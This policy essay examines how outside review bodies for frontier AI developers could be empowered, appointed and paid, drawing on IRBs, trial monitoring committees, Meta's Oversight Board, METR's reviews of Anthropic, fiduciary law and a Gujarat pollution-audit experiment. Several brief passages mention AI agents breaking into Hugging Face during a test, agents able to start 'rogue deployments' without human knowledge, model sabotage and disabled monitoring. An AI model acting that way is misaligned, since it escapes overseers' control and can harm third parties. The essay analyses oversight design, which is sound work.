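The Common Rule applies mainly to research that the federal government funds or conducts. In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether moods were contagious. Cornell University researchers worked on the study, but Cornell's board decided it had nothing to review because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. Facebook had no duty to follow the Common Rule because it was a private company using its own money.

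Under the regulations, boards should also not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. This limit makes sense for a committee protecting the patients in one trial. In an AI review body's mandate, it would exclude much of what people fear from frontier models, since most of the potential victims have no part in the testing.

### Data monitoring committees recommend

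Clinical trials use a second kind of body, the data monitoring committee, which has less formal power but more information. It is a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who look at a trial's results while the trial is still running. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats the committee as an adviser in both its 2006 guidance and the draft replacement it published in February 2024. The committee recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial, and the sponsor, usually the drug's manufacturer, decides. Sponsors commonly promise to indemnify the members.

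A sponsor still has good reason to listen. In a blinded trial, the company may know that 42 patients have died, while only the committee knows that 30 of them were taking the new drug and 12 the placebo. The FDA advises sponsors to keep these interim comparisons from their own staff, so that nobody running the trial can adjust it to suit the results. A sponsor that rejected a recommendation to stop would be overruling the only people who had seen the evidence. The FDA also expects sponsors to report recommendations about participants' safety to the agency and the trial's review boards.

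The committee that oversaw AstraZeneca's American Covid vaccine trial showed in March 2021 how much influence advice can have when it becomes public. On 22 March the company announced that the vaccine was 79 percent effective at preventing symptomatic disease, based on 141 cases among more than 32,000 volunteers, counted up to 17 February. The committee, which had seen later data, wrote to the company and federal officials that day to object. According to press accounts of the letter, the committee put the likely figure between 69 and 74 percent.

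Shortly after midnight, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a government agency that had supported the trial, announced the committee's concern that AstraZeneca might have used outdated information. The company promised fuller results within 48 hours. On 25 March it reported 76 percent efficacy, based on 190 cases.

The committee had no power to make AstraZeneca change its figure, and the correction was only three percentage points. The company's margin of error for the new figure ran from 68 to 82 percent, which included the old one. The peer-reviewed figure, published in September, was 74 percent. The committee corrected a selective account of the evidence, and it did so in three days because of arrangements that a mandate can copy. It saw the data directly and could write to someone other than the company who was willing to publish. If it had written only to the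 company, its criticism would have stayed private. AstraZeneca also still needed the FDA's authorisation to sell the vaccine in the United States, so it had a strong reason to avoid a dispute about its honesty.

### Meta's Oversight Board does both

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up its Oversight Board in 2020 to hear appeals about what people may post. The board's ruling on an individual post binds Meta unless carrying it out would break the law. On policy the board only makes recommendations, to which Meta has undertaken to reply publicly within 60 days. (Canadian law divides an investment fund's conflicts of interest in a similar way, with a committee's approval needed for some and only its recommendation for others.)

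In June 2023 Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It also made a nonbinding recommendation that Meta suspend his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but in August declined to suspend the accounts.

Meta's Oversight Board makes the final decision on individual posts, but Meta decides the rules and most of their consequences. In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board complained that April that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had published nothing about any prior human rights assessment, but it had no power to reverse them.

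A reviewer who can block a model for breaching a developer's safety policy, but can only comment on the policy itself, may lose grounds for an objection when the developer rewrites the policy. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had changed its dangerous-capability threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that its models may give relevant actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The change may have good technical reasons, but it would have removed a possible objection from a reviewer with binding power only over compliance. A mandate to enforce a policy should fix the version that applies or require the reviewer's consent to any change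 that weakens it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the fullest public record of outside advice to a frontier developer. METR lists one from October 2025 and four from 2026, published in March, May, October and November.

The May review covered "automated R&D", the danger that a model could do scientific research on its own, speeding up weapons work or AI development. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe by this route from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Claude model, was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) graded each main claim on whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether the reasoning held up, and whether METR agreed.

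Anthropic's own tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest extra tooling. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50 percent chance. METR pointed out that someone who put the chance at 45 percent would give the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Five people initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also objected that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before automating all of it.

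METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. It based its view partly on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field.

METR describes no duty on Anthropic to delay anything, change its conclusion or adopt METR's recommendations, which included a larger survey with neutral wording and finer-grained answer options. The model was already on sale. Anthropic planned to correct the survey result, and METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of the report as received and one that assumed the expected corrections. It had done the same in March, when METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work.

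Strictly speaking, METR's May review was a private comment that Anthropic allowed it to publish. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, but it let METR say throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. The same veto applied to the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight and based it only on the company's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summed up METR's position as questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low.

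By November METR was plainly publishing an opinion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) mentions only one control, a right to redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had used it. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that new terms for METR's embedded team, announced in October, also rule out a veto over its findings. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need the company's approval to publish.

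No rule required a response to the November findings, but Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him promising a report within weeks on the speed of the company's AI progress, where it stands against its own policy, and new safety steps. A comply-or-explain clause would have produced roughly the same response, but here Anthropic chose the deadline and the questions.

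Who decides whether a threshold has been crossed matters because reasonable people can disagree. One trigger in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. Anthropic decides whether this has happened, since the policy says the threshold is met "if we determine" that it has. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. The central estimate almost exactly matches the doubling in the policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and the policy and thought the threshold had already been crossed. In August, Anthropic had described its research as significantly faster but not yet twice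 as fast.

Even a METR finding that was binding on Anthropic would not have stopped development on this point. The measures planned for that threshold include ambitious security projects, closer logging of AI development and externally reviewed risk reports. Anthropic (2026) has said only that it remains free to pause where the policy doesn't require it to.

The policy gives outsiders some say over whether a review takes place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 required an independent third party to review a report if the model was "highly capable", a very high bar, and Anthropic judged the report "significantly redacted". Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review and approve the choice of reviewer. The Next Web found that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report. The right to request a review is useful, but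 it doesn't give the reviewer's opinion any more force.

### The options for an AI ethics board

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists possible responsibilities for such a board, including advising the company's directors, overseeing model releases, supporting risk assessments and acting as a contact point for whistleblowers. It treats whether the board's decisions should be binding as a separate question. A drafter can therefore give the board a different degree of authority for each responsibility. For example, the same board might approve releases, comment privately on risk assessments and publish an annual opinion on the safety policy.

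The board's voting rule can change the outcome. Suppose a board of eight splits four to four over releasing a new model. The developer must wait if release needs a majority, but may go ahead if a halt needs one. A mandate should specify what happens on a tie and whether an absent member counts towards the total.

### Why give a reviewer binding power

The main argument for binding power is that a company under commercial pressure will set advice aside when following it is expensive, as Axon did with its ethics board's advice on the Taser drone. AI developers' safety policies also leave them plenty of room to do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the policies of twelve companies and found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to steps as serious as pausing development. The policies often left unclear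 who had the final decision or a veto. The median company scored 20 percent on risk governance, although a company that adopted the best practices found in the group would have scored 75 percent.

These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may behave better than its documents. In a reply that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic first had models of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. He estimated that waiting gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. This is his account of his own company, but a delay of that length is a real sacrifice. METR's reviews don't show how Anthropic would respond to an outright objection, because in May and November METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk was low.

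But I expect reviewers who can block a launch to face more pressure than those who only advise, because the company has to persuade them before it can launch.

Paying and appointing such a reviewer then needs much more care than it does for an adviser.

Anthropic raises a different objection in its scaling policy. If one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the less careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This is a serious argument against letting a reviewer halt a single company under a private contract, but a much weaker one against a public body that covers every frontier developer. Anthropic more or less accepts this. Its policy says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate, which amounts to requiring approval across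 the industry.

### Why leave the decision with the developer

Developers know far more about their models than an external reviewer does, so a badly informed reviewer with veto power could block a harmless model or demand the wrong fix. IRB members also usually know less about a study than the scientist proposing it, so they require the scientist to explain why the risks are reasonable. Like monitoring committees, AI reviewers can also gain knowledge that the developer lacks, for instance by running tests the developer has never seen.

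If the reviewer has the power to approve or reject a model, its mandate must specify whether approval depends on the reviewer's own view of the risk or on what the developer's evidence establishes. In its May review, METR believed the risk was very low, but Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. If Opus 4.6 had needed METR's approval, it would have passed the first test and failed the second. If the mandate doesn't specify which test applies, the reviewer will have to choose, probably in the week before a launch.

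A second argument is that the company should answer for its own product, and will find it easier to avoid doing so if someone else has approved the release. When it announced the Accenture deal, Anthropic said that embedded evaluators make its accountability "more verifiable" without reducing it. Section 46.112 offers a way to keep the company accountable even when the reviewer has binding power. An IRB's approval permits a study, but university officials can still reject it. An AI mandate can likewise state that the reviewer's approval is necessary for release but not sufficient, and that the developer must make and record its own decision.

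An engineer may also be more willing to disclose a worrying test result to an adviser than to someone who could cancel the project. METR's experience gives this some support. For a pilot study in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR had no power over the companies, and each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information.

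The same study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), acknowledges that the evaluators' need for good working relationships affected their judgement calls. They sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and they tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. They stood by their conclusions, but an adviser who depends on companies for continued access has a reason to soften its criticism, and the public can't easily tell how much it has done so.

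A mandate can combine some benefits of advisory and decision-making bodies by having one party gather facts and another decide. For emergencies, the FRONTIER Act has the IVO report and the Commerce Secretary decide. This won't completely reassure an engineer, who can guess who will receive the report.

### Matching the power to the decision

Release is the easiest decision to make subject to required approval, because the developer chooses the date and can plan for a review. The case for approval is strongest when a developer intends to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then keep a copy and no later order can recover them all. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw a model after release. For that developer, approval could apply only to the first release of a model above a stated capability threshold, with a published opinion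 for minor updates. The approval requirement needs a deadline for the reviewer and a rule for what happens if the reviewer misses it. For the most dangerous models, a missed deadline should count as a refusal, and a replacement reviewer should be on call so that one person's illness doesn't delay a release for a month.

Internal use is harder to control because it has no launch day. Staff may start thousands of agents in an afternoon, and no reviewer could approve each one. Yet internal use can cause harm, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. METR concluded from its pilot that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", which are groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust, but METR expected that to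 change considerably within months.

One workable arrangement is to require the reviewer's approval when a developer starts a new class of internal use, such as letting agents work overnight with open internet access. Within an approved class, it is enough for the developer to comply with ordinary findings or explain why it hasn't. After an incident, the reviewer should be able to suspend that class of use for a few days while it and the company find out what happened.

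A reviewer should normally advise on whether to continue a training run, rather than decide. This is where the developer's advantage in knowledge is greatest and delay is most expensive, since the chips sit idle. However, developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from one, so the usual complaint that a halt would destroy the work is exaggerated. A short halt mainly means lost time and money.

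Agreeing in advance on the grounds for halting a run would make the decision depend less on one reviewer's judgment in the moment. In clinical trials, sponsors often agree statistical stopping guidelines with the monitoring committee before anyone has seen a result. A developer and a reviewer could likewise agree, before a run begins, which events justify halting it, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed environment or someone finding that the monitoring system has been switched off. The reviewer could then stop the run for 72 hours if any one of those events occurred. A longer halt should require a decision from a public authority that can impose the same rule on the developer's competitors.

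## To whom the body owes its duty: fiduciaries and advisers

A reviewer who can halt a training run still has to decide whose interests to put first. A three-day halt might protect the public but cost the developer's shareholders millions of dollars. A contract to give competent advice doesn't settle this, because it obliges the reviewer to work carefully for the developer, usually the only other party, and creates no loyalty to anyone else.

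### What fiduciary status adds

A fiduciary owes loyalty as well as care. Suppose an evaluator tests a model competently and rightly concludes that it is safe, but has secretly taken $200,000 from a chip supplier that wants the model released. Under an ordinary contract, the developer that hired her would struggle to claim much, since it got sound advice and lost nothing. If she was the developer's fiduciary, it could claim the $200,000 without proving any loss. To keep the money, she would have had to disclose the arrangement in full and get the developer's consent.

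Courts apply this rule strictly. In 1966 Britain's highest court held that a solicitor named Boardman must give up his profit on shares he had bought using information he gained while acting for a family trust. He had acted honestly, and the trust, which owned shares in the same company, had made money too. But the court allowed him generous pay for his work. A beneficiary can also ask a court to cancel a transaction made in breach of the duty, order compensation or remove the fiduciary.

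But only the beneficiary can claim these remedies. The evaluator's beneficiary is the developer, so a hospital that the model later harmed could not claim the $200,000. Calling a reviewer a fiduciary therefore achieves little until the mandate specifies to whom she owes loyalty. Courts also tend to presume that businesses bargaining at arm's length are not each other's fiduciaries, so a drafter who wants the duty should state it explicitly.

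A fiduciary may advise or decide, and so may a reviewer who is nobody's fiduciary.

| | Advises | Decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Fiduciary** | A pension plan's investment adviser | A pension plan's investment manager, who buys and sells without asking |
| **Not a fiduciary** | An AI evaluator under an ordinary testing contract | An EU notified body that grants or refuses a certificate |

A notified body must be impartial, which people sometimes confuse with being loyal. An impartial examiner favours neither the manufacturer nor the patient, while a fiduciary must take the beneficiary's side. The White House Accord uses the word "independent", which implies at most that the reviewer won't take the developer's side.

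### American pensions: the adviser and the manager

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most private employers' pension plans in the United States. Section 3(21) defines fiduciaries by what they do, and it covers anyone who gives a plan investment advice for a fee. Section 3(38) defines an "investment manager", who has the power to buy and sell the plan's assets. The manager must be a bank, an insurance company or a registered investment adviser, and must acknowledge in writing that it is a fiduciary. Pension professionals distinguish "3(21) advisers" from "3(38) managers", although the managers are also fiduciaries under section 3(21).

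Suppose a pension committee hires a 3(21) adviser, who recommends a fund that charges 1 percent a year. A version of the same fund charges 0.4 percent, but the adviser doesn't check for cheaper versions, and the committee accepts the recommendation without asking about them. On a holding of $50 million, the savers lose $300,000 a year. The adviser may be liable for careless advice. The committee may be liable too, because it kept the power to decide and had to use its own judgement.

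If the adviser had recommended the cheap version and the committee had chosen the expensive one anyway, the committee would have to answer for the choice. The adviser would still have to act, because a fiduciary who knows of another fiduciary's breach must make reasonable efforts to remedy it.

If the committee had instead appointed a 3(38) manager, and the manager bought the expensive version, the manager would be liable for the purchase because it had the power to make it. The committee would normally be liable only if it had chosen the manager carelessly or failed to check its work from time to time.

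Under ERISA, a retirement plan member, another fiduciary or the Labor Department can sue a fiduciary who breaches their duty. That fiduciary must personally repay the plan's losses and hand over any profit made by misusing the plan's assets. ERISA also voids most contract terms that would excuse a fiduciary from liability in advance.

An occasional adviser may not owe a fiduciary duty. A 1975 Labor Department regulation treats an adviser as a fiduciary only if it gives individualised advice regularly and both sides understand that the advice will be a primary basis for the plan's decisions. In 2024 the department tried to extend the definition to more one-off advice, but two federal courts in Texas suspended the change before it took effect. An AI evaluator who runs a single two-week test would probably fall outside a definition similar to the 1975 one. The written acknowledgement that ERISA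 requires of managers is a better model, because it prevents disputes over who accepted which role.

The transfer of responsibility suits AI review less well than pension management. A pension manager who takes over an investment decision also makes the trade, but after a reviewer approves a release, the developer still runs the model, watches for misuse and decides when to withdraw it. A mandate can make the reviewer answerable for the approval without relieving the developer of any responsibility.

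### Canada: one committee, two levels of power

Every investment fund sold to the Canadian public must have an independent review committee of at least three members to examine conflicts between the fund and the company that manages it. The rules are in the Canadian Securities Administrators' *National Instrument 81-107 Independent Review Committee for Investment Funds* (2026), which provincial regulators adopted jointly. Members must act in the best interests of the fund. They owe this duty to the fund and, "for greater certainty, not to any other person".

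The committee's approval is compulsory for some of the most dangerous transactions. For example, a manager that runs two funds might want the first to buy $5 million of bonds from the second, and could help the second by setting the price too high. Before acting, the manager must decide what it proposes to do, in light of its written policies, and refer the plan to the committee. It may proceed only if the committee approves, and the committee may approve only if it finds, after reasonable inquiry, that the result is fair and reasonable for the fund.

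The committee might approve a trade on condition that the manager get two outside price quotes. If the manager skips the quotes and the committee finds out, it must notify the regulator in writing as soon as practicable. The regulator may then consider making the manager unwind the trade and pay the costs.

Other conflicts need only a recommendation from the committee. Suppose the manager wants the fund to hire the manager's sister company as bookkeeper for $400,000 a year, when outside firms charge $300,000. The manager must refer this plan to the committee too, and must supply the information the committee reasonably requests. If the committee concludes that the deal is not fair and reasonable, the manager must consider that view but may still go ahead after notifying the committee in writing.

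The committee can then require the manager to write to every investor at least 30 days before the change, setting out the recommendation and the manager's reasons for rejecting it. The committee's annual report must also describe the episode, including the manager's reasons and the outcome, if known.

Thirty days' notice is useful to investors because most of them can sell. A person living near a hospital that depends on vulnerable software has no stake in a frontier model to sell and can do very little with notice of its release. An AI mandate that adopts the recommendation procedure should therefore require notice to someone with the power to act on it, such as a regulator, as well as to the public.

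Two other parts of the Canadian rules would transfer easily to AI review. The committee may speak to the regulator about anything, and the manager may not try to prevent it. This partly makes up for the committee's dependence on the manager to refer matters. In their commentary, the regulators suggest that a committee might alert them if it receives very few referrals. An AI reviewer could do the same if a developer never seems to send it difficult cases.

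If the same committee serves both funds in the bond trade, its members owe loyalty to both the buyer and the seller. The Canadian Securities Administrators acknowledge this conflict and tell members to follow their charter and the ordinary standard of care. This works well enough for two bond funds because a market price can be fair to both.

### Britain's committees for pension savers

Many British workplace pensions are contracts between the saver and an insurance company, with no trustees to look after the saver. Since 2015 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has required the firms that run them to set up independent governance committees, although firms with smaller or simpler schemes can use a lighter arrangement. The committees mainly judge whether savers get value for money. The rule requires a committee's terms of reference to provide that it "will act solely in the interests of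 relevant policyholders" (FCA, 2015).

The committee can raise a concern with the firm's board, and the firm must take reasonable steps to address it, but the committee can't cut a fee or move anyone's savings itself. If the firm departs in any material way from the committee's advice, it must give the committee its reasons in writing. A committee that remains dissatisfied can take the matter to the FCA, alert savers and their employers, or make its concerns public. The comply-or-explain rule has more force here than it would between a developer and a reviewer alone, because the FCA supervises the firm and can use its wider powers if the explanation is poor.

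Under Hargreaves Lansdown's *IGC Terms of Reference*, the committee should escalate when the company has not, "in the IGC's opinion", addressed its concerns satisfactorily. Because the test is the committee's opinion, a firm can't block escalation by insisting that it has dealt with the problem.

Royal London's *Independent Governance Committee terms of reference* (2026) address the conflicting loyalties of committee members who are also company employees. Employees ordinarily owe loyalty to their employer, but the company expects these members to act solely in savers' interests when they sit on the committee, and they should be able to do so without breaching their employment contracts. An embedded evaluator from a consulting firm needs similar protection, since her employer may hope to sell the developer other services. Her employment contract should state that she breaches no duty to the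 firm by writing a report that loses the firm a client.

The committees are not straightforward fiduciaries. The FCA's rules bind the firm, which must write the duty of loyalty into the committee's terms. The rules don't call the members fiduciaries or spell out a saver's right to sue them, and savers rely mainly on the regulator to enforce the duty. A committee that is set up by the company but acts for outsiders is probably the closest existing model for an AI reviewer whose contract is with the developer.

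### Who would the beneficiary be?

American pension plans, Canadian funds and British workplace pensions all keep lists of their savers, who want much the same thing from a reviewer, which is to have their money invested well at a fair cost. By contrast, an AI review body could owe its duty to any of several parties, whose interests diverge.

The simplest option is for the body to owe its duty to the developer, which is already a party to the contract. But a reviewer who owes the developer undivided loyalty would have trouble justifying a public report that damages it. A company's lawyer owes her client the same loyalty, and she is not expected to publish her doubts about the client.

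Shareholders are a better choice in financial audit, where the main danger is that managers will mislead them. In AI safety, shareholders may gain from the danger. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion can release a model now or spend six months strengthening its safeguards. Releasing now earns an extra $3 billion but carries a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage and bankrupts the company. Shareholders can lose only the value of their shares, so the risk costs them $1 billion on average, and early release leaves them $2 billion better off. A reviewer loyal only to the shareholders should therefore recommend release, even though the average damage to society is $10 billion.

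This pressure is likely to grow as developers list on stock exchanges. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would ask investors for patience during its first years as a public company while it spends billions.

Users disagree with one another. A security researcher wants a model that finds flaws in hospital software, while the hospital wants to keep that ability from criminals, who may also be paying users. Widening the group to the whole public adds patients waiting for a drug that the model might help discover, and people who fear that someone will use the model to start an epidemic.

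### Why a duty to everyone is hard to enforce

A reviewer who owed loyalty to all these people could defend almost any decision, citing the patient if she approved the model and the hospital if she refused. Courts would struggle to identify a breach, and few would let any of the eight billion beneficiaries sue.

American corporate law already contains a duty of this kind. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. That benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

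Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in a listed company they need to hold 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion, so an investor with one 750,000th of the company could sue, while a hospital with no shares could not. The investor would probably lose, because the law protects a director whose decision was informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it.

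A mandate can avoid much of this by narrowing the reviewer's duty. It could require her to give an honest and careful opinion on whether a release creates a material risk of mass casualties, and to put no other interest ahead of that opinion. The patient and the hospital may disagree about how much risk is acceptable, but neither gains from a false account of it. This largely solves the problem for a reviewer who only advises. One with binding power must still trade one group's interests against another's, so her mandate should also state how much risk is too much.

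### Duty to the client, with a right to report outside

The simplest arrangement keeps the developer as the client but lets the reviewer bypass it. Canada's committees owe loyalty only to the fund but can communicate freely with the regulator. A drafter can create this arrangement by contract, without waiting for legislation, and the developer knows exactly what it has bought.

A reviewer with a right to report may not use it, either because she wants to keep the client or because she worries that reporting would be disloyal. The contract should therefore record the developer's advance consent to such reports, state that reporting to a named authority does not breach her duties of loyalty or confidentiality, and make some reports compulsory.

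In the United States, a financial auditor that finds an illegal act materially affecting a listed company's accounts must report it to the board if managers fail to put it right. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it doesn't, the auditor must send its report to the Commission by the end of the next business day, even if it resigns. An AI contract could use the same steps and deadlines for a serious safety failure, with a government AI institute in place of the Commission.

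### A public-interest duty that a regulator enforces

A statute can instead require the reviewer to serve the public and can empower a regulator to enforce that duty. The regulator doesn't need to own shares or wait for an injury before it investigates and removes a reviewer that approves every model it sees. It can also publish a standard that settles some of the conflicts between patients, hospitals and security researchers in advance.

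The FRONTIER Act comes close to this design because its independent verification organizations would hold federal licences and lose them if they lost their independence. Its standard would still leave each organization to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, which is the hardest part of owing a duty to everyone.

This approach concentrates enforcement in one office. If the regulator lacks staff or answers to an administration that wants faster releases, members of the public have no other recourse. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by letting outsiders complain and requiring the regulator to publish its reasons when it doesn't act. California's AB 1405 provides for complaints by individuals.

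A statutory duty is the strongest choice where a legislature is willing to act, because someone with legal powers can enforce it on behalf of people who never signed a contract. Until then, the most a private contract can reliably provide is a duty to the client combined with mandatory reporting to outside parties.

### The purpose trust, and what Anthropic's trust does

A purpose trust serves an aim instead of a beneficiary. Courts have traditionally been wary of such trusts because somebody must be able to sue a careless or dishonest trustee. Charities are the main exception, and an attorney general can sue on their behalf. Delaware also permits trusts for other purposes, and the trust document or a court can appoint someone to enforce them.

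Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a Delaware purpose trust with the same purpose as the company. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, the company and groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough could enforce the trust. Anthropic did not list the public, whom the trust exists to benefit, among those who could enforce it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors and does not certify models, but people could easily mistake it for a safety review body because of its trustees' backgrounds. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Kahn (2026) reported in October on the newest trustee, a physicist, in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

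Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes how control of the company is currently divided. The trust holds a special class of stock that generally lets it elect and remove the "Class T" directors, who make up a majority of the authorised board. The stock has no claim on profits and no vote on other general shareholder matters. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on those matters, which include electing the remaining directors.

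The trust might not keep its majority in a dispute with the founders, because it could be sure of only three of the seven board seats. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors outright, and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal. The blogger thezvi adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he calls "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

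The trust influences any particular model only indirectly. The filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, so they work through the directors they choose and the advice they give (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trust elected both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Once elected, though, these directors owe their duties to the company rather than serving as the trust's delegates, and they must balance all three of the company's statutory interests.

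If a trustee learned on Friday that Anthropic would release a model on Monday, and that an outside reviewer considered it unsafe, she could urge the directors to wait. The trustees could also vote to remove some of the directors, but the powers in the filing don't allow them to block the release.

Outsiders have had trouble establishing some of the trust's powers. In October a *Wall Street Journal* article, republished as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. loops found that the company's charter, as it stood earlier that month, required advance notice to the trust of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. This requirement was probably meant to give the trust time to act through its directors. A purpose trust that supervises safety on the public's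 behalf should publish its trust agreement, since outsiders can't otherwise tell what the trustees have promised or who may enforce those promises.

A trust of this kind could still help a review body. Anthropic's trust can already request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewer. If it also signed the reviewer's contract, received the findings at the same time as management and had the right to sue when the company shut the reviewer out, a party with no financial stake in an early release could enforce the contract.

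## Appointment, payment and conflicts of interest

A reviewer who is required by contract to serve the public may still rely on the developer for her fee, next contract or next job. If she could lose any of these by reporting an unfavourable finding, she has a conflict of interest. The conflict exists whether or not it changes what she writes, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it has.

The effect of such conflicts is hard to measure because a researcher has to know what an honest report would have contained. Pollution is one of the few subjects where this is possible, since a second inspector can measure emissions from the same chimney.

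### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, western India. Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors. An auditor visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and filed a report with the regulator. The scheme had formal safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, the regulator could strike them off for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

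Auditors and factory managers told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Taking and analysing all the samples at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so auditors who charged 15,000 were presumably making up some of their readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the state's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

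- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, who never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
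- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the backchecks found 59 percent of readings above it. Auditors put 73 percent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the backchecks found 19 percent. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant.

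The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent, but auditors still reported suspiciously many plants as just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to it than at the plants that had hired it. The improvement therefore did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

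The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the fall at 28 percent. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

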